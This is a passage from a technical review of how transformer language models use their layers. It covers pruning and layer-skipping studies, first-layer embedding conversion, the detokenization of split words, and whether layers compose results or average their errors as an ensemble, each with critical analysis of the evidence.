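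Performance declined most steeply on GSM8K and ARC under most of the alterations. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends more on layer order than common sense does. In one example, a model with a few middle layers running in parallel set up the right multiplications for a shopping problem but calculated $16.50 × 3 as $50.50 instead of $49.50. If arithmetic needs several layers in a fixed order, even the middle layers are not simply an ensemble.

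The pattern held in other models, with some variation. Llama2-13B and 70B lost performance at a similar rate when the researchers skipped the same share of layers, and Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

The researchers never moved or parallelised the first and last layers as a group. Their evidence about these layers comes from single skips and swaps, and from the cosine similarity between states at different layers. In Llama2-13B, the similarities divide the layers into four groups, which are the first layer, layers 2 to 4, a large middle group, and the last one or two layers. In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the final group is always a single layer. If that layer has a distinct function, "the last layers" would mean a fixed number of layers, whereas Csordás and colleagues' linear maps suggest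 a fixed share of the depth. But layers with similar states do not necessarily have similar functions, so this is weak evidence that the claim about the last layers holds at any depth.

### What pruning does to the two ends

Engineers who prune models have tested larger deletions, and have often fine-tuned the model afterwards. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with 32 to 80 layers. To remove $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the streams before and after every possible block of $n$ layers:

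$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}$$

They deleted the block with the smallest angle and then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred million tokens of ordinary text. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat until they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Accuracy fell sharply to the level of guessing when they removed more.

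The smallest angles were in the deeper part of the network, so the method mostly kept the early layers, though Qwen models also had a few shallow blocks with small angles. Blocks that included the last layer had the largest or nearly the largest angles, and Gromov and colleagues conclude that one should never drop the final layer. They based this conclusion on how much the layer changes the stream and did not test it by deleting the layer.

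A simpler rule keeps the last layer and deletes the $n$ layers just before it. Without healing, which is a short fine-tuning of the remaining layers, this damaged Llama-2-70B badly even when $n$ was small, and its accuracy fell quickly to near chance. After healing, the model did about as well as when the deleted block was chosen by angle. The layers just before the last one therefore matter to the original model, but healing can largely make up for their loss, at least on these tests.

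In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the layers of Llama2-7B and Baichuan2-7B one at a time. They found most of the redundancy in the middle and later layers, while the initial layers and the last one were often more critical. Removing the last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37 on a sample of 100 book texts. Removing only that layer's MLP raised it to 12.35, and removing only its attention raised it to 7.65.

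Men and colleagues had expected the last layer to be among the most redundant, because the stream grows through the layers and makes late updates relatively small. They suggest that the last layer's MLP works with the unembedding as part of the token classifier. This result weakly supports the fixed-map version of the claim about the last layers, because attention, which a fixed map can't reproduce, hardly matters in this layer. But the MLP is nonlinear, and its importance doesn't show how well a linear map could replace it. Deleting a layer tests only one fixed map, the one that leaves the stream unchanged, and another might do far better.

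Men and colleagues choose which layers to prune using a score called Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. The measured damage from pruning varied greatly with the test. In a compressed version of Llama2-7B, deleting nine of the 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, but MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 43.2% to 43.4%. In the ordinary version, a similar deletion cut the summarisation score from 19.4 to 0.7. Llama2-13B kept most of its summarising ability after losing a quarter of its layers.

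Men and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate when a model has to write a long answer. Gromov and colleagues tested a related idea by having Llama-2-70B reason in writing before answering MMLU questions. Its accuracy again stayed flat over a range of deletions, though it started at 43%, compared with 69% without written reasoning. But GSM8K and HellaSwag scores dropped with any amount of pruning. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so long answers can't be the whole explanation. Gromov and colleagues count it as a reasoning task, whereas the Painters paper groups it with tasks that need little reasoning and tolerate reordered layers. It is therefore hard to say which abilities depend on the deeper layers.

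### Why pruned models collapse abruptly

If the layers formed an ensemble of equally useful members, performance should decline gradually as layers are removed. With independent errors, the error variance of an average over $M$ members is proportional to $1/M$, so removing half of them would only double the variance. The sudden drop in MMLU accuracy doesn't fit this well. Part of the drop could come from the measure, since an answer counts as wrong as soon as another option scores slightly higher. But before healing, the next-token loss also rose rather sharply at about the same point. After healing, the loss rose slowly and smoothly, even where MMLU accuracy dropped suddenly.

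Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. They studied multiple-choice questions in Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B. At each layer, they applied the logit lens and computed what they call the decision margin, the score of the correct option minus that of the best wrong one, averaged over $N$ questions:

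$$\mathrm{DM}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(z_{i,c} - \max_{j \neq c} z_{i,j}\Bigr)$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is the score of option $j$ on question $i$, and $c$ marks the correct option. The margin stayed negative through the early layers, then rose above zero fairly suddenly. It crossed zero a little past the midpoint in the two Llama models, but only about five-sixths of the way through Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before the change the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase.

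Shi and colleagues then removed layers one at a time, always choosing the one with the lowest Block Influence, and restarted from a better version when accuracy dropped too fast. In the Llama models, the first layers removed were all in the Decisive Phase, and the models kept working. Once layers in the Silent Phase were removed too, the margin stayed negative up to the last layer and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3-4B, which has fewer layers after the change from the Silent to the Decisive Phase, collapsed earlier. Across models and tasks, the position of this change had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of layers that could be removed before the collapse, but with only three models, this is weaker evidence than it looks.

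Results from deleting single layers near the change in Llama3-8B partly support their account. Average accuracy over seven tests was 68.7% without the layer just before the change and 75.9% without the layer just after it. The difference came from four of the tests. On the other three (BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande), the model did equally well or slightly better without the earlier layer than without the later one.

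Pruned models can still reach some of the original model's later states. After half of Llama3-8B's layers were removed, the average state at the end of the pruned model most resembled that of layer 24 in the original, but the state at the position where the model gives its answer resembled that of layer 9. Fine-tuning partly restored the change in margin when 37.5% of the layers were removed, but not when 40.6% or more were.

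The decision margin does little to explain why a pruned model collapses. A model that gets most questions wrong will usually end with a negative margin, so a negative margin in a collapsed model mostly shows that its accuracy is low. Even a model that guesses among four options has a negative margin on average, since the best of the three wrong options usually scores higher than the correct one. Llama2-7B has a negative margin on HellaSwag at every layer, even before pruning. The logit lens can also give misleading results for early layers. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) cites a different explanation, in which the threshold depends on a sparse and irregularly distributed set of critical parameters.

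Still, the pattern fits the contrast Csordás and colleagues found between the two halves of Llama 3.1 70B. Any ensemble-like behaviour is more likely to occur in the second half.

The pruning order shows little about the first and last layers. After half of the layers were removed, all three models still had their first layer and at least their last two, but this shows only that these layers change the residual stream too much to be selected by their Block Influence scores. In Qwen3-4B, layers 2 and 3 were among the first seven removed, so some early layers also change the stream only slightly.

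### From robustness to ensembles

Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections let training form ensembles of shallow sub-networks, so that no single path is essential. Belrose and colleagues instead follow Greff and colleagues in taking the same kind of robustness as a sign that adjacent layers hold similar representations, and they see each layer as refining a prediction. As evidence, they repeated the gradient measurement of Jastrzębski and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the update pointed down the gradient of the loss at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but this is far more than chance would give for vectors of over eight million numbers, since only 5% of random pairs fell below −0.0006.

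Gromov and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that doesn't require layers to act as an ensemble. They argue that although layers build on one another's results, deleting one can be harmless if its update is small, because the next layer still receives nearly the same input. If so, deleting early layers should do more harm than deleting late ones, since more layers come after them. *Void in Language Models* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues, who attribute the small effect of deep layers to pre-norm. If they are right, some of the robustness is a side effect of the architecture.

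All three accounts predict that removing a single middle layer does little damage. To tell them apart, one has to look at how the later layers respond. Deleting layer $l$ changes the final stream by

$$\Delta h_L = -u_l + \sum_{k>l}(\bar{u}_k - u_k)$$

where $\bar{u}_k$ is layer $k$'s update after the deletion. In an ensemble of independent members, the sum would be zero. But a small total change can also arise when $u_l$ is large and the later layers make up for its absence.

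When a layer's update is missing, later layers can make up for it, which researchers call self-repair. Lad and colleagues treat this as evidence that a model behaves like an ensemble, because it suggests that the model has parallel routes to the same answer. They cite *The Hydra Effect* by McGrath and colleagues (2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* by Rushing and Nanda (2024). Self-repair does suggest redundancy, but it is also evidence against the layers being independent, because a later layer can make up for a missing update only if its own update depends on whether the earlier one is there.

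The final normalisation can compensate for some of a deleted layer's effect even if the later layers' updates don't change. Suppose the missing update was as long as the rest of the final stream and at right angles to it. Without it, the stream is shorter by a factor of 1.41, and the final normalisation scales up the rest by the same factor. The rest of the stream then has more influence on the logits, which helps if it already favoured the right token. Because of effects like this, a harmless deletion doesn't prove that the layer contributed nothing.

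Conversely, harm from deleting a layer does not show that the layer supplies essential information. A layer's update is the sum of its average over many texts and a part that varies with the input, $u_l = \mu_l + v_l$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation replaces the update with $\mu_l$ and so removes only $v_l$. If later layers rely on a large constant $\mu_l$, zero ablation will make the layer look crucial even when $v_l$ carries almost no information. Belrose and colleagues make this argument about single directions in the stream, where they use mean ablation, but they do not compare the two methods on whole layers. Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation to keep their deletions comparable with their layer swaps.

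The difference between deleting a layer and replacing its update with a fixed vector matters most in the first and last layers, where updates tend to be large. If much of the last layer's update were the same for every input, deleting the layer could ruin the predictions even though a fixed vector could replace most of what it does. That would support the claim that the last layers apply nearly the same transformation to every input.

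Deleting the first layer leaves layer 2 with bare token embeddings, which it was not trained to process. The main doubt is therefore whether a drop in performance comes from this mismatch or from lost information. Fine-tuning after the deletion can help separate the two. Gromov and colleagues conclude from their experiments that such fine-tuning repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not teach the model new knowledge. However, their method selects blocks that change the residual stream little, so it doesn't show whether the remaining layers could learn to work without the first one.

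## What the first layers compute

Deleting the first layer does far more damage than deleting almost any other, and there are two main explanations. One is that the first layer converts each token's embedding into a form that later layers can use. The other is that the first few layers join the pieces of split words (detokenization), and that later layers can't work with unjoined pieces. Models do both, but the conversion of embeddings explains the damage better.

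### The first layer as an extension of the embedding

Lad and colleagues conclude from the deletion results that the first layer belongs with the embedding more than with the other layers. They write that without the first layer, the rest of the network is blind to the "instant context". If they mean the current token, this can't be literally true. Each token has its own embedding, which stays in the residual stream when the first layer is deleted, so later layers still get the information about which token it is, though not in the form they normally get it.

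In GPT-2 Small, later layers seem to get the token's identity from the first layer's output rather than from the embedding. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in that model, reports that subtracting the token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP did not hurt performance, with the loss going from 3.047 to 3.044. One reason may be that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Apart from normalisation, the raw embedding of token $a$ therefore adds $e_a \cdot e_b$ to the score of token $b$, the same amount that $b$ adds to the score of $a$. But "Obama" often follows "Barack", while "Barack" rarely follows "Obama", so some part of the model after the embedding has to supply the difference.

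In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters for the weights that predict the next token from the current token alone. They did this by training a mask that sets most of the other weights to zero. About 10 million weights were enough regardless of model size, and the largest share was in the first layer's MLP. Removing these weights from the full model badly hurt its predictions. Chang and Bergen also fitted linear maps from each layer's states to the input embeddings and to the final states. The first layer rotated the residual stream sharply toward the final states, so much of the change from representing the current token to representing what follows it happens in a single layer.

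The damage from removing these weights and the sharp turn in the first layer support the embedding-extension account better than the weights' location does. The location is weaker evidence because the masks also favoured the first MLP in models with random weights, though the resulting predictions were worse.

How much the first layers change the embedding's structure may depend on the type of embedding. In *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), the embedding of a GPT-2-type model grouped tokens by form and meaning, and the first two layers replaced that grouping with one based on context. In a version with embeddings built from each token's bytes, the first two layers kept the original structure. Both models had 124 million parameters and little training, so larger or more fully trained models could differ.

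### Whether the first layer sees only the current token

The first layer's attention output $a_1$ depends on earlier tokens at every position except the first, so Lad and colleagues' statement that the layer is "*only* a function of the current token" is false for the layer as a whole. It is true of the first MLP in models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, such as Pythia, GPT-J and CodeFuse-13B, because that MLP receives only $h_0$. In GPT-2 and Llama models, the first MLP receives $h_0 + a_1$, so its output also depends on context. *Copy Suppression* therefore removes the first layer's attention to define an "effective embedding" for GPT-2 Small that depends only on the current token.

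The attention in GPT-2's first layer also has a pattern suited to joining words. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, calculated its scores from the weights of GPT-2 Small without running the model. They could do this because the first layer's input is just a token embedding plus a position embedding. The part of a head's score that depends on both tokens but not directly on their positions is

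$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W^{QK} e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and an earlier token, $W^{QK}$ holds the head's weights, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ come from normalisation. When the current token is "iens", two of the twelve heads give their highest score, out of all 50,257 tokens, to "sap", as in "sapiens". One of them ranks "Al" second, as in "Aliens". Other parts of the score favour nearby positions. However, a high score shows only where a head tends to look, and not whether later layers use what it copies.

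### How a model joins the pieces of a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested what later layers use. They took English words that Llama2-7B normally treats as one token and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They ran the intact and split versions of each word and measured the cosine similarity between their residual streams at the word's last position, after layer 31 of 32. They call this similarity canonicity.

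Canonicity tracks the model's behaviour fairly well. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. When "advanced" is split into "advance" and "d", a split with low canonicity, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

To separate the role of attention from that of the MLP, they paired splits that worked with splits that failed:

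- In 6,409 pairs, the words share their last piece. Examples are "po" + "or", with a canonicity of 0.91, and "err" + "or", with 0.48. The last position starts from the same embedding in both, so any difference must arrive through attention.
- In 6,254 pairs, the words share their first piece, as "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51) share "fo". Attention has the same earlier piece to copy from, so the difference must come from the last piece and how the model processes it.

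They then copied one component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed one, and ran the rest of the model. The score is the share of the gap between the two runs that this closes. At 0% the patch has no effect, and at 100% the failed run is as close to the successful run's word as the successful run is.

With a shared last piece, patching the attention output of layer 2 closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. (Busigin and Pinter call this Layer 1 because they count from 0.) With a shared first piece, the same patch closed 1%, while patching layer 2's MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in a signal about the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the local signal.

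When the last piece was shared, patching any part of layer 1 had no effect. The first layer's attention can carry information from "po" to "or", but in Llama2-7B it seems to carry nothing that helps join them. Lad and colleagues' statement is therefore wrong about what the architecture allows, but nearly right about what this model's first layer contributes to joining words.

This result also makes detokenization a poor explanation for the damage from deleting the first layer. If the damage came mainly from failing to join word pieces, deleting layer 2 should be about as harmful. In Pythia 6.9B, copying the whole stream after layer 2 already closes 62% of the gap, yet Belrose and colleagues found only the first layer of that model crucial. The comparison is imperfect, because many words are single tokens and a failure to join pieces would harm only some predictions.

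Most of the attention effect in layer 2 comes from three of its 32 heads. One closes 17% of the gap alone, the other two close 7% together, and all three close 39%. The effect comes from the content they copy from the first piece, since patching their attention patterns changes almost nothing. Their outputs point only weakly toward the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. For two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cosine similarity typically differs from zero by about 0.016.

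Llama2-7B processes "poor", split into "po" and "or", roughly as follows. The figures for each step are averages over many words.

1. The embedding matrix gives each position a vector for its own piece, with no information about the other.
2. Layer 1 processes the pieces almost separately. Removing its MLP's output at the last position harms canonicity about as much as removing layer 2's.
3. In layer 2, a few attention heads at the position of "or" copy a weak signal from "po".
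4. Layer 2's MLP receives "or" together with this signal, and its output moves the stream toward the state that the intact word "poor" would produce.
5. MLPs in the next layers continue the work. After layer 3, the stream at the last position contains enough information to close 80% of the gap. After layer 31, its cosine similarity to the stream for the intact word is 0.91.

Copying layer 2's attention output from this run into the run on "err" + "or" makes the later state resemble "poor" more than "error". Across all such pairs, this patch raised agreement with the intact source word's top next token from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for successful splits. The effect is fairly specific to split words. On a matching measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

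The MLP's role is less certain. Copying its output from "folder" into "food" also copies information about the last piece of "folder", which could help even if the MLP didn't join the pieces. A useful control would copy the output from another word with the same last piece but a different first one. Pairs with a shared last piece give cleaner evidence, because the MLP's output can differ only through what attention brought in. For these pairs, patching the output closed at most 28% of the gap, in layer 3. This supports the idea that MLPs use the signal from attention, but suggests that the joining is spread over more than one MLP.

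Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the output of layer 2's MLP by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1, then declined. They argue that the lack of a threshold rules out the MLP looking up each word in a kind of memory. That doesn't follow, because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. Scaling a vector retrieved by lookup would also produce a smooth curve, so a better test would vary the MLP's input.

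### Longer words and other models

Words with more pieces take more layers to join. In Llama2-7B, the residual stream contains enough information to close 80% of the gap after layer 3 for two-piece words and after layer 7 for six-piece words. Going from two pieces to three adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one. The positions between the first and last piece relay information, each within a window of two or three layers. The window starts about one layer later for each successive position.

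Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. The depth of these steps depended on the positional encoding, the method a model uses to represent token order. Learned absolute encodings add a trained vector for each position to the embedding. Rotary encodings (RoPE) rotate the vectors that attention compares, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to that distance.

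| Positional encoding | Models | Gap closed after layer 2 (two pieces) | 80% closed after layer (two pieces) | 80% closed after layer (four pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B; Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B; Llama2-7B; Gemma-2-2B | 52–83% | 2–4 | 6–7 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 51% | 6 | 18 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL; GPT-Neo 1.3B; OPT 1.3B and 6.7B | 2–26% | 6–11 | 12–18 |

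Model size matters little by comparison. For words split into two pieces, all three Pythia models reach 80% after layer 4, although they have 16, 24 and 32 layers and the largest has 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. This stage therefore seems to take a fixed number of layers in Pythia rather than a fixed share of the depth.

The twelve models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that positional encoding is the cause. GPT-J and GPT-Neo come close to a controlled comparison because they share a tokenizer, training data and type of MLP. GPT-J reaches 80% after layer 2, and GPT-Neo after layer 6. But GPT-J is also larger and runs attention and the MLP in parallel. The parallel design is probably not the reason, because Llama2-7B and Gemma-2-2B reach 80% almost as early without it.

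Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the preceding token directly, whereas a model with learned absolute positions must first compute which token that is. Kamoda and colleagues found that the first layer of GPT-2 Small attends more to nearby tokens, so GPT-2 models have some of this information. But in GPT-2 Large and XL, the stream after layer 2 closes only 2.3% of the gap. Either these larger models work differently from GPT-2 Small, or attending to the right pieces in the first layer isn't enough to join them.

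Busigin and Pinter place detokenization in the first 6–30% of layers across all architectures, which roughly fits words split into two tokens. For words split into four, it takes 18 of BLOOM's 30 layers and 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48. By these depths, the necessary information has reached the last position, but the model may not have finished combining it. A residual stream that merely contained both tokens of a word could pass the test if later layers combined them.

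The stream after an early layer can be used to predict whether a split will succeed. For Llama2-7B, Busigin and Pinter averaged the stream after layer 3 over the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, subtracted the average for the lowest fifth, and scored new splits by how far they pointed in that direction. The AU-ROC, which is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in natural text (guessing would give 0.5). Leaving out the middle three fifths of splits made the task easier. Across the twelve models, the AU-ROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in text.

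### Earlier work on implicit vocabularies

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used the term "detokenization" for the way early layers turn split or compound words into a representation of their meaning. Lad and colleagues later looked for attention heads that do this, which they call subjoiner heads. They compared sequences of 16 tokens in which the last four formed a word, such as "shenanigans", with sequences that did not end in a split word. In some early heads of Pythia 2.8B, the last token of the word attended most strongly to its first token, and this pattern did not appear in the comparison sequences. They also measured how much attention goes to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Attention strongly favoured nearby tokens in early layers and became less local in deeper ones.

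Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, proposed the two-step account that Busigin and Pinter refine, in which attention gathers the pieces of a word and MLPs retrieve the whole word. In Llama2-7B, the last piece of a two-token word attended strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90%. They also split one-token words into pieces and compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input embeddings. At layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. This is much deeper than layer 3, but the tests measure different things, because a state can contain everything later layers need to identify a word without yet resembling its embedding.

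Kaplan and colleagues also removed the MLP updates that most resembled the intact word, about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates had little effect. Such a drop was likely because they selected updates that resembled the word, so a second test is more informative. When they split country names and asked for the capital, accuracy fell from 88% to 41% with the selected updates removed, and to 74% with random updates removed.

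Unlike Busigin and Pinter, Kaplan and colleagues also tested words that the tokenizer always splits. They put the state of each word's last piece into a prompt to repeat the word. The model could repeat 77% of these words from the state of at least one layer, and 64% from states of layers 5–7. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has an "inner lexicon" that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but doesn't contain every word.

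Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* by studying how information about tokens disappears. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a relevant meaning. They trained linear probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from the stream. The probes' accuracy dropped quickly in the early layers at the last piece of a split word or a name, but not at other tokens. This fits the idea that one representation replaces the separate pieces, but a linear probe can also fail because the information has changed form. When they used the drop to list the model's implicit vocabulary, they recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts.

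Newer work gives models an actual lookup table. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Engram, which uses the last few tokens to fetch a stored vector and adds it to the stream, scaled by how well it fits the context. They compared it with a model of equal size and compute in which each token uses only some of the MLPs. With Engram, scores were 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. They attribute this to early layers no longer having to reconstruct common names and phrases, leaving more layers for other work. The table performed better in early layers, which fits this account, although the table also frees attention for more distant text. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15.

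### Composition within a short path

The early computation is shallow in the sense that joining two pieces of a word takes few steps. The attention and MLP of Llama2-7B's second layer do much of the joining, and a path through one layer has length 1. But the attention has to come first. The MLP receives $h_1 + a_2$ and can't combine "po" with "or" at that position unless attention has brought in information about "po". The two parts are therefore not interchangeable members of an ensemble, whose independent estimates of the word could be averaged in any order.

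In the parallel design used by Pythia and GPT-J, a layer's MLP doesn't receive that layer's attention output. A signal that attention brings in at layer 2 can't reach an MLP until layer 3, so composition takes at least two layers.

The three attention heads also don't seem to act independently. Together they close 39% of the gap, more than the 24% sum of their separate effects. This is only suggestive, because later layers process the combined signal nonlinearly and the score itself isn't additive.

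The relays are partly redundant, since disrupting all the relay positions of a four- or five-piece word at once does 1.4 to 1.6 times as much damage as the summed effects of disrupting each one separately. Removing the output of layer 2's MLP leaves canonicity at 0.78, well above the average of 0.65 in the worst fifth of splits, which suggests that other layers do part of the joining. But the relays are alternative routes between positions, and a later MLP still has to combine the signal they supply with the last piece.

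## Whether layers build on one another or average their errors

Llama2-7B has to run attention before an MLP to join "po" and "or", so at least some of its early computation builds on earlier steps. The results of Csordás and colleagues for Llama 3.1 70B suggest that layers continue to build on one another through the first half of the model, whereas Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers between the first and the last average out their errors. These conclusions conflict for the layers between the first one and the midpoint, but neither places error averaging at the very start.

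### The size and direction of updates

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K. At each layer they divided the length of the update by the length of the stream. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention. Growth of the stream alone would have made the ratio decline gradually.

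They also measured the cosine similarity between each update and the stream it joins:

$$\cos(u_l, h_{l-1}) = \frac{u_l \cdot h_{l-1}}{\|u_l\|\,\|h_{l-1}\|}$$

They interpret a negative value as a sign that the layer is erasing something already in the stream, a positive value as a sign that it is strengthening it, and a value near zero as a sign that it is adding something new. The value was near zero at layer 1, mostly positive for a short stretch after that, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle, at about the depth where the updates shrink, it became positive, and the layers began to strengthen what was already there.

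Csordás and colleagues take the near-zero value at layer 1 as a sign that this layer mainly gathers context from neighbouring tokens. The value fits equally well with a layer that converts each token's embedding into a different form, since both would add a vector roughly perpendicular to the embedding. They also point out that a layer may erase one feature and write another in the same update, in which case the cosine hides the new one. The part of an update that lies along the stream changes only the stream's length, which the next normalisation cancels, so a positive cosine is weak evidence about what later layers receive.

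The pattern is common but not universal. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) repeated both measurements on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models. In most of them, later updates were smaller and pointed more in the direction of the stream. In Phi-1, later updates seemed to point less in that direction. Csordás and colleagues found that updates shrank less in the later layers of Qwen 3 models than in those of Llama models.

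### Skipping a layer and measuring the later updates

Size and direction don't show whether one layer uses another's result. To test this, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer $s$ at a time and calculated the relative change in the update of every later layer $l$:

$$R_{s,l} = \max_{\text{prompts},\,t}\; \frac{\|u_{l,t} - \bar{u}_{l,t}\|}{\|u_{l,t}\|}$$

The bar again marks an update after the skip. They took the maximum over prompts and positions $t$ rather than the average because a model might use some late layers only in rare cases that need deep computation.

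Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later updates much less, but altered the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the late layers do important work but depend little on one another. This doesn't show that the late layers average their errors, because the results would be the same if each layer added something different and necessary.

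In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped layer $s$ only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the updates only after it, so any change had to travel through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later updates, except for a few layers at the very top, and it changed later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did. The second half therefore seems to produce few results that the model reuses when it processes later tokens. Logit lens readouts begin to approach the final prediction at about the depth where these effects weaken.

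When an early layer is missing, however, every layer after it receives an altered stream, so the changes can accumulate. Layer 60 might change its update only because layers 20 to 59 have changed theirs. To isolate direct dependence, Csordás and colleagues ran a third test, in which they subtracted layer $s$'s update from the input of layer $l$ alone and left everything between them unchanged. For future tokens, they found a sparse pattern in which a few pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, depended strongly on each other. Induction heads would produce such pairs. The first half therefore contains particular routes that run through several layers, rather than one long chain in which every layer needs the one before it.

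The results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, in a version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions, and, less clearly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, early layers seemed not to use one another's results from earlier positions. They added information to the stream, and the model began to combine it across positions only around layer 40 of 64, with much of the combining happening in a single layer. Of the models tested, this one comes closest to fitting the claim that early layers act like an ensemble. But the finding concerns only information that travels between positions, so early layers could still build on one another within a position.

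Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same ratio on Qwen3-8B, also with ten GSM8K problems. They found the largest changes after skipping layers in the middle of the stack, rather than throughout the first half. In both studies, later layers depended least on what the final part of the stack adds.

### What the skipping test can miss

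The result reports the largest change across all tokens in the sample. For layers in the second half, this maximum is low, so no token produced a large change, which is stronger evidence than a low average would be. For layers in the first half, the maximum is high, but a single token can cause that, perhaps one where the normal update is so short that any change is large in proportion. The result may therefore overstate how often first-half layers depend on one another. The sample is also small and specialised, with only ten mathematics problems.

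The size of the skipped update is a more serious problem. For a small update, and ignoring changes in the layers between,

$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|} \approx \frac{\|J_l\,u_s\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

where $J_l$ holds the first-order effects of layer $l$'s input on its update. The ratio shrinks in proportion to $u_s$, whatever layer $l$ does with it. Suppose that changing a layer's input by 10% changes its update by 20%, and that other changes have proportional effects. Skipping an update 30% as long as the stream gives a ratio of 0.6. Skipping one 5% as long gives 0.1, although the later layer is just as sensitive in both cases.

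In Llama 3.1 70B, the updates and the ratio shrink at about the same depth, so update size probably explains part of the contrast between the halves. It may not explain all of it, because the same small updates matter for the output. The unembedding evidently responds to directions in the stream that have little effect on later layers. Dividing each ratio by the relative length of the skipped update would give a fairer comparison.

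High ratios are also ambiguous because they can come from unfamiliar input rather than a missing result, especially when the first layer is skipped. The direct test has a similar weakness, but it disturbs only one layer's input at a time.

Even with these reservations, the results are evidence against early layers being independent members of an ensemble. If they were, their ratios would be near zero, but the ratios are high in most of the models tested. Early layers could still be independent only if the mismatch with training accounted for nearly all of that difference.

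### Three ways to use depth

Liu and colleagues compared models of different depths. They distinguished three ways a model could use additional layers and worked out how the residual stream and the loss should behave in each case. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers.

| Regime | What a layer does | Predicted effect on the stream | Predicted loss from limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Builds more abstract features from earlier results | Simple inputs stop changing early; extra layers add new stages after the existing ones | Depends on the data |
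| Procedural assembly | Takes a small step along a smooth path | Steps shrink as layers are added; neighbouring updates point in similar directions | Typically $1/L^3$ once training has converged |
| Ensemble averaging | Approximates the whole change, with its own error | Steps shrink as layers are added; neighbouring updates are only weakly correlated | Typically $1/L$ |

The $1/L$ prediction follows from ordinary averaging. Suppose the layers together have to change the stream by $v$, and each contributes $(v + \varepsilon_l)/L$, where the errors $\varepsilon_l$ are independent and have mean squared length $\sigma^2$. The total is

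$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{v + \varepsilon_l}{L} = v + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\varepsilon_l$$

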